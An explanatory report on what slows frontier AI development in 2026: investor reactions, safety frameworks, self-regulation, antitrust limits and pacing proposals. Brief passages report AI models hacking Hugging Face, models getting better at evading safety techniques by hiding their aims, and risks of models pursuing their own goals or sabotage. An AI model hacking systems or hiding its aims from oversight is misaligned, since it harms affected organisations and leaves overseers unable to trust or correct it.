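Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, shortly after Amodei's announcement. They closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The day's rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value, the opposite of what one would expect if shareholders punished developers for slowing down.

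Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to news. They first work out how much a share would probably have moved anyway:

unexplained return = actual return − β × market return

Here β (beta) is how strongly the share usually responds to the whole market. If β is 1.5 and the market rises 1%, the share should rise about 1.5%. A rise of 15.9% would then leave 14.4% for the news to explain. A good study also needs:

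- a long record of ordinary trading, usually several months, from which to estimate β and the size of normal daily swings
- news that investors did not already know
- no other important news at the same time
- many similar events, so that chance movements average out

The rise on 30 November meets none of these conditions. Anthropic had been on the stock market for only six trading days. If its prospectus described the same training delay, investors already knew about it, yet the shares opened 34% above the sale price on their first day of trading.

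Other news may also have affected investors. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. On the day itself, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography, one describing a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The ability of Anthropic's models may have impressed buyers more than the company's caution did. Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on AI's intelligence. If investors thought OpenAI would slow down too, they had less reason to fear that Anthropic would fall behind.

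The shares had also just fallen from about $111 at the open on 19 November to $91.88 at the close on the last trading day before the announcement. The jump recovered about three-quarters of that loss, so some buyers may have bought because they thought the shares had become cheap.

The cost an event study would have to detect is also small. At a discount rate of 10% a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by six weeks lowers its value by about 1.1%. In Gan's example, which also counts the lower chance of winning the race, a six-week delay costs nearly 4%. If the share price normally moves 5% a day for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 100 similar announcements to distinguish a 1% effect from chance. The true cost could be even smaller if most research continued.

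Even a perfect measurement would be weak evidence about whether investors control the pace. Anthropic's shareholders could not have reversed the decision, and those who bought in November knew that the founders and the trust held nearly all the power. People who strongly disliked that arrangement probably didn't buy. Still, investors probably didn't think the delay would cost Anthropic a fifth of its value, because the other news would then have had to raise the price by about 45% to produce the same close.

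OpenAI has no public share price, so the best evidence about its investors is what they told reporters. They were already unhappy and wanted faster growth when OpenAI announced the August pause, and some were disappointed that it had not done more to catch up with Anthropic. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to 刘. The pause cannot have caused those results, because they cover the months up to June.

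### Customers, lenders and the prospectus

Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in September that the two companies' pledges to slow down had made some start-up customers uneasy. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model may be worried by such a pledge because it is counting on a better model next year. Worried customers would not necessarily leave, though, because a customer that wants to switch needs a rival with a better model, and the two leading suppliers had made similar pledges.

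Customers may care more about safeguards that interrupt their work than about a delayed release. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. If the checks flag a possibly unauthorised action by the model, ChatGPT users may have to approve the next step. For companies that connect Astra to their own software, the task stops. A business that runs long automated jobs overnight could lose more from these interruptions than from getting a new model six weeks late.

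News reports of the delays do not mention any lender that raised its interest rate or demanded early repayment. Lenders had little reason to do either, since Anthropic was still selling its existing models and had just completed the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic has contracted to pay about $8 billion for compute every six weeks over the coming year, but the delay did not waste that money, because customers and other research could use the chips. A long hold on releases would worry lenders more, because Anthropic's bills would keep growing while its models became outdated.

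Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than competitors' and may affect revenue growth. It also warned that its directors' duty to the company's public purpose may conflict with shareholders' financial interests and lower the value of their shares. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are not predictions, but they would make it hard for a shareholder who sued over a six-week delay to claim surprise.

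The same document gives shareholders reasons to want some caution. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warnings that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe even if the whole industry pooled its resources. Anthropic also says in the document that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. An uninsured accident could bankrupt the company. Yet shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while the damage to everyone else could be far greater. They may therefore support delays that protect their investment and object to longer ones that would mostly protect other people.

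### Slowing down alone

Safety concerns can slow a frontier developer. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training, days after its closest rival said it did not need to pause. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". No investor is known to have tried to dismiss him or Amodei for slowing down.

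Competition still matters. According to Siddiqui, Altman was telling staff by September that he might try to arrange a joint pause with rival developers, which suggests that he saw limits to what OpenAI could do alone. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. The two companies also slowed down within four months of each other, so each gave up less of its position than it would have if the other had kept going at full speed.

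The delays were short relative to the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days. Even if all its research had stopped on those days, a company that had doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, would need only another 25 days to get back to its old schedule. In Gan's model, a developer refuses even a one-month delay unless the delay would greatly reduce the danger to the developer. Anthropic may have accepted six weeks because it considers the danger that great. But if the delay set Anthropic back only a few days, it gave up much less than the developer in the model would have.

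Anthropic's hold on new releases could become a harder test because it has no fixed end date and affects the products that bring in revenue. If the filters take six months to improve and OpenAI releases a better model in the meantime, Anthropic will have to either break its promise or lose customers.

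## Whether developers can be relied on to regulate themselves

Developers write, apply and can change most of the safety rules for frontier AI, an arrangement called self-regulation. Anthropic, for example, could end its hold on releases by announcing that it had changed its mind. The most important rules are in a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

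Critics argue that such rules will fail just when they matter most. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety costs a developer speed or revenue.
2. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.
3. Developers write their own safety rules and can change them.
4. Nobody outside the company can enforce those rules.
5. The rules will therefore give way when they become expensive.

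Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Both had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, and both left when he returned. They had joined hoping that OpenAI's unusual structure would make it more responsible than other companies. They know OpenAI from the inside, but they were on the losing side of the dispute over Altman, so they are not neutral.

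Some critics argue that nobody will invest billions in a developer that might refuse to sell what it has built, so even a company founded to make AI safer has to behave like any other to stay at the frontier. In their view, its safety framework mostly reassures politicians who might otherwise pass laws.

Neither version assumes that executives are dishonest. A company can keep a rule for ten years while it costs $10 million a year, then sincerely decide to drop it in the month when keeping it would cost $10 billion. Outsiders could have learned little from the company's good record about what it would do at the higher cost.

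### What customers pay for

Some safety work pays for itself. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent account balances. But customers may not pay for as much safety work as is needed.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses business or pays a penalty. The supplier can train the model on more safety data, which helps every agency, and each agency can add training of its own. An agency's costs are then:

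cost per sale = a + b ÷ (F + S^ρ)^β

F is the safety data the agency collects, S is the data the supplier collects, and a is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model. The rest is the cost of accidents, which depends on how expensive they are (b) and how quickly more data prevents them (β). The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general data helps an agency less than data about its own customers.

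Competition pushes the travel agencies in the model to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Suppose five agencies sell similar trips, with a similarity of 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. If one of them makes its chatbot safer and earns $11 more as a result, $8 of that comes out of its rivals' profits, so the industry gains only $3. The agency decides how much to spend on safety based on its own $11 gain. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for about 1.9 times as much data as would maximise the industry's profits.

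More competitors do not necessarily mean more safety. When the agencies have more rivals, each makes fewer sales and gains less from a safer chatbot, so it is not willing to pay for as much safety.

The supplier may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it sells to ten firms, and spending n million dollars on safety saves each firm √n million. The best amount for everyone together is $25 million, which saves the firms $50 million. But the supplier negotiates its fees after it has spent the money. If it can get only half of the savings, spending $25 million just earns its money back, while spending $6.25 million brings in $12.5 million, so it chooses the smaller amount. The firms would gain by agreeing to pay more for a safer model, but each of them bargains alone.

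A frontier developer is the supplier in this model. It can make AI safer for thousands of businesses at once, but it may have less reason to do so than they would like. Tsoy's supplier has no competitors, though, and rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might push all of them to spend more on safety. In the model, a legal minimum for safety also raises this investment, unless it is so strict that the supplier leaves the market.

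These results cover mistakes that customers can notice and punish, such as rude replies or bad advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, which developers have much less incentive to prevent. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion. Shareholders would rather accept the risk than pay $50 billion to remove it, even though removing it would be worth four times that to the world.

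### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and listed the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

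Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. It reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

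The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers.

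The timing fits the critics' argument. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. It had also changed its rules in May 2025, when it announced that its main security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model to which it applied that standard.

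But expense doesn't fully explain the February change. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which involved much of the work the old rule would have required. It also argued that the old rules gave it a reason to deceive itself. If a company has to pause when it declares a model dangerous, its staff will be tempted to conclude that the model isn't quite dangerous enough to require a pause. A rule without an automatic penalty may produce more honest reports, but it also leaves the company free to report a serious danger and carry on.

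Observers disagree about how much the change matters. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its promise, and that some now consider all developers' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. But they point out that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to ignore a danger, since breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators.

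In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a training run even though it had dropped its public promise to do so. Dropping the promise did not stop the company from slowing down, but it made it harder for outsiders to predict when it would. Anthropic had published eight versions of the policy by May 2026, and some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

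### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause had always contained an exception. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

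OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

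Such clauses can let one careless company lower everyone's standards. Suppose three developers all require strong filters, and one of them releases a dangerous model without any. The second weakens its filters to compete, but keeps them a little stronger than the first company's, and the third does the same. The last two have both followed their own frameworks, but the public has lost most of its protection.

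A conditional promise can also help developers cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can slow down together because each will speed up again if the other does. A firm that promised to go slowly whatever happened would give its rival less reason to hold back. Anthropic's current promises about competitors try to use this in the other direction, by offering more caution if others are cautious too:

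| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Safety at least as good as theirs | Yes |
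| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A "highly capable" model is one that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its own pace, mostly because of AI, suggests such models are no longer hypothetical. But it is hard to see when either of the first two promises would apply. OpenAI and Google are usually a few months behind or ahead, so Anthropic rarely has a clear lead. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about the safety of every rival, and developers keep much of that evidence secret.

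When Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are, its new policy therefore applies looser requirements than the old one did. The company used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if it learned that rivals were careless. It now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if it learns that rivals are careful.

The people who decide whether a threshold or an exception applies also usually work for the developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They need approval from the board and the trust if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

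OpenAI also changed its rules under pressure. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after judging that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. At that level, the existing rules required safeguards during development as well as before release. The rewrite could be a way round those rules, or a sensible response to a danger that OpenAI had previously only imagined. Over the following weeks OpenAI paused some training and delayed Astra, which favours the second explanation. In September it went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous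 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

A company can also weaken a rule without changing its text, by removing the people who apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Whether developers keep their pledges

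In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little above half. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero on it.

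Some companies with a zero may have protected their models well and kept quiet about it, which is often sensible. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check, even if the company keeps it.

Anthropic has published a list of its own lapses. In a 2024 review of the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late and left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In another area, its tests were not designed to show whether a model had the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones.

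These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting them. Yet the public had no independent way to find out about them. Anthropic has since promised to hire an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not to judge whether its decisions were safe.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety research a fifth of its compute was much more demanding, and the responsible team reportedly never received that share. Developers seem to keep easier promises more often than demanding ones, as the critics would predict. But there are too few well-documented cases to be sure, and the pauses in 2026 show that developers sometimes make sacrifices that no published rule clearly required.

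### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff are often the only people who can tell the public that a developer has broken its rules, which is why the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, attracted so much attention. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

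Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

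If the researchers gave METR or other companies secrets that had no bearing on safety, most employers might have dismissed them too. If they shared only what METR needed, then OpenAI punished them for helping an outside investigation. OpenAI has not released enough detail for outsiders to tell which happened.

The dismissals may affect other employees even if OpenAI's reason for them was legitimate. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. A researcher who isn't sure what is allowed may tell outside evaluators less, unless OpenAI gives staff clear written permission to share what the evaluators need.

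### The race to the top

Supporters of self-regulation hope that competition can improve safety. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the staff and customers of rival companies will ask why those companies don't have it. The rivals will then copy it to avoid losing staff or sales. Amodei and others call this a race to the top.

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that developers can regulate themselves. After Anthropic published the first one in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar policies. In 2025 alone, 12 companies published or updated a framework, according to Bengio and colleagues, although most measures to manage the risks remained voluntary. Williams and Freund trace parts of the laws in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks, and OpenAI now publishes a separate document on how its practices meet some of these laws. Outsiders can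 therefore now enforce some requirements.

Developers are most likely to copy cheap safeguards. A filter that costs $50 million a year may spread if a company without it would lose a large customer or several leading researchers. A six-month delay probably will not spread, because rivals would gain more from going ahead than they would lose in reputation. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards has the same limit, since it applies only when the cost is similar to what the rival paid, and it does not require a delay.

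A leading developer can also lower standards by example. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that those companies will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises, perhaps without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

Anthropic's defence of that retreat is stronger than it may seem. Williams and Freund describe three choices it had. It could have kept the promise and paused, perhaps losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much danger its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last, because they think an honest policy is better than one the company won't follow.

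This defence assumes the world would be more dangerous if Anthropic fell behind. In Gan's model, where all developers are equally dangerous, a developer that holds back alone still makes a catastrophe considerably less likely. If the company that pauses is much safer than the others, the benefit is smaller and could disappear. But several developers each believe they are the responsible one, and any of them can use the same reasoning to justify not pausing. A promise to pause is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the company's opinion of itself.

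The defence also doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up as much as it did. Williams and Freund suggest promises that would have weakened its position only slightly, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability. They add that if developers can't slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind them all.

Profit-seeking companies sometimes support AI safety laws, though critics expect them to resist. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company can also want a stricter law for selfish reasons, if the law slows its rivals too.

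### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with widely varying results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical companies feared stricter laws and a loss of public trust, and a few years later their trade association adopted a code of good practice called Responsible Care. Members had to promise to follow the code, but at first the association did not require independent inspections or punish members that didn't follow it.

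Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government pollution records for thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their type of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better image. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

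Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the programme, but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, self-regulation worked better where the companies themselves would have been harmed.

The nuclear industry went further after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, when American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. It gives the plant a confidential rating and discusses the results with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The operators' insurer also charges more for plants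 with poor ratings.

The operators also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one more serious accident could have ended nuclear power for all of them. Plants ran more reliably in the following decade, but government rules also became stricter, so the improvement can't be attributed to INPO alone.

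Even INPO needed a regulator's backing. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then strongly criticised the owner's management, and the company's top executives left.

Frontier AI in late 2026 meets few of the conditions that helped INPO succeed:

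| Condition | American nuclear power under INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies do not compete for the same customers | Mostly, because utilities had local monopolies | No |
| One company's accident is costly for the others | Yes, by law and through public opinion | Partly |
| Experts from outside the company inspect it | Regularly | Sometimes, usually on terms the developer accepts |
| Insurers charge more for poor safety | Yes | Not in any comparable way |
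| Experts agree on what safe practice is | Largely | No |
| A regulator can shut down unsafe work | Yes | Only to a limited extent |

AI developers most resemble reactor operators in that one company's accident could hurt them all. A serious accident might bring strict laws or frighten customers away from AI altogether. But after a smaller one, many customers would move to a rival, which gives the rival less reason to help prevent it. Reactor operators, by contrast, could share safety lessons without worrying that another utility would use them to take their customers.

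Insurance would be hard to copy, because insurers have little history to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from. They could still base developers' premiums on their record on smaller harms, such as hacks or leaks of customer data. That would reward better security, but it might do little about dangers that have not yet occurred.

Inspection is easier to introduce, as METR's work inside Anthropic shows. But Anthropic could limit what METR examined and published, and an AI version of INPO would need the right to choose what it examines. It would also need consequences for companies that failed, because otherwise a developer could ignore a bad inspection and keep training its models.

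## What governments do to the pace

A government can make every developer within its reach slow down at once, so a cautious company would lose fewer customers to careless rivals. But governments also compete with each other, and one that fears falling behind may want its developers to hurry. In 2026, the United States government rejected a pause because of China, but it also held back several American models.

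### The July 2026 statement

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the main AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google's vice president for AI safety. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might be a reliable way to check how many chips a foreign developer is using for training.

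The signatories are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

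The signatories also write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Some of them run these companies, so they know the pressure firsthand. They blame competition and do not mention investors. The pressure could be resisted, since OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks and Anthropic postponed a training run in November.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

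If all developers wanted to slow down, they could in theory sign an agreement without waiting for a government. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, called for developers to pause together when tests found dangerous abilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause in that situation. A September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint slowdown immediately and let outsiders verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

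Such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a deal between rivals to fix prices or limit output, whatever its purpose. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release better models for six months, their customers would get worse products than they would have under competition, and the companies might save billions on training. Customers who proved the deal was illegal could claim three times their losses.

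A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Judges might be more lenient towards a narrower agreement, such as one to share safety tests, but no court has ruled on an AI slowdown.

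Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could impose a limit itself or exempt an agreement from competition law. The Justice Department could state in advance that it did not intend to challenge a plan, though customers could still sue.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit separately. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as companies individually committing to common limits. But a court might still infer a secret deal if rivals held talks and then announced matching limits, and a company could drop a promise it had made on its own. American courts allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so developers have a legal reason as well as a practical one to ask the government for limits.

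### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan. The plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlines an American law with two direct controls on the speed of AI progress.

One proposal is a waiting period, meant to stop AI models from building their own successors without people understanding or controlling the process. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could not use it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Another proposal is a set of capability thresholds. If a model reached one without a matching improvement in safety and security, the government could block its release, its use inside the company, or further training. Power over training would affect research directly. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*,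 Amodei had asked only for a power to block deployment.

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which is a way of expressing pretraining loss:

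loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit might forbid developers from training a model that scores below a certain perplexity on a shared set of texts.

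Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could cheat on such a limit. A model can be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives words with a Z zero probability, its perplexity on text containing them is infinite. A less obvious version would be to train a model with a loss of 1 to give those words a probability of one in a billion. If 1% of the words in the test contain a Z, each adds 20.7 to the total loss instead of about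 1, and the average rises to 1.2. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, that increase would hide more than a year of progress. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data.

The table compares the three measures. Neither company has worked out the details, so some entries are partly inferred.

| Proposal | What counts | Who checks | What a cheater gains |
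|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Days before a new model helps with capability research | Evaluators inside the company and a government agency | A better research tool than its rivals may use |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Dangerous abilities compared with safeguards | The developer, official or licensed testers, and the government | Earlier training, use or sale of a risky model |
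| Capability limits (Altman and Brockman) | Perplexity and other measures | Not specified | A more capable base model than its rivals may train |

If a new model made research 50% faster, a developer that secretly used it during a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would get 30 to 45 days ahead, and it could repeat this with every new model. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because researchers using a forbidden model look much like researchers using a permitted one. A secret pretraining run would be easier to detect, since it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

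A developer could also avoid the wait, while still following the letter of the rule, by improving its models in small steps, none "significantly" better than the last. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the main milestones by about two to five months, but he assumes that it applies to every improvement, and a looser rule would delay them less.

Capability thresholds leave the most room for argument, because someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over these judgements. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts it more than he trusts companies to weigh the dangers of their own work. But he would rather limit how much compute developers may use for AI research.

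Each of these limits leaves unused progress that a developer could exploit later. Suppose a perplexity limit stays in place for a year while researchers find ways to train models three times as efficiently. A company that then broke the limit could immediately train a model that would have needed three times as much compute the year before. Spies could also steal the new methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because the benefit of the extra time could outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards.

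Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking other measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. Independent evaluators inside the company would monitor the figures. These evaluators would need firmer rights than METR had at Anthropic.

Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait on its own, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference roughly shows how much more caution a developer will accept when its rivals must follow the same rule.

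### What existing rules do to speed

Most of the rules in force by late 2026 make developers disclose more about safety. They do little to slow them down.

| Rule | Main requirement | How it could delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | It sets no limit on speed |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Fines for breaking the developer's own promises |
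| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety practices, report serious incidents | Only indirectly, through fines |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
| US export controls | Keep sensitive technology from certain foreign users | Officials can restrict access to a model |

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Accord sets no maximum speed, though a company might decide to wait if an auditor finds a problem.

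In June, Amodei described similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws. They rest on the idea that developers should disclose their safety procedures so that legislators can later write better-targeted rules. Under California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, a large developer does not need the state's permission to train or release a model. But if it promises in its safety framework to withhold a dangerous model and releases one anyway, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so a company that fears the fine may promise less.

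The EU has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for refusing. For a company with a turnover of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. But the Act generally does not cover research before a model goes on the market. A developer that disagreed with the Commission could keep training, sell the model elsewhere and lose only its European customers.

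In mid-2026, the American government delayed AI models without any new law. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and restrict who could use parts of it. Developers later imposed delays of about the same length on themselves.

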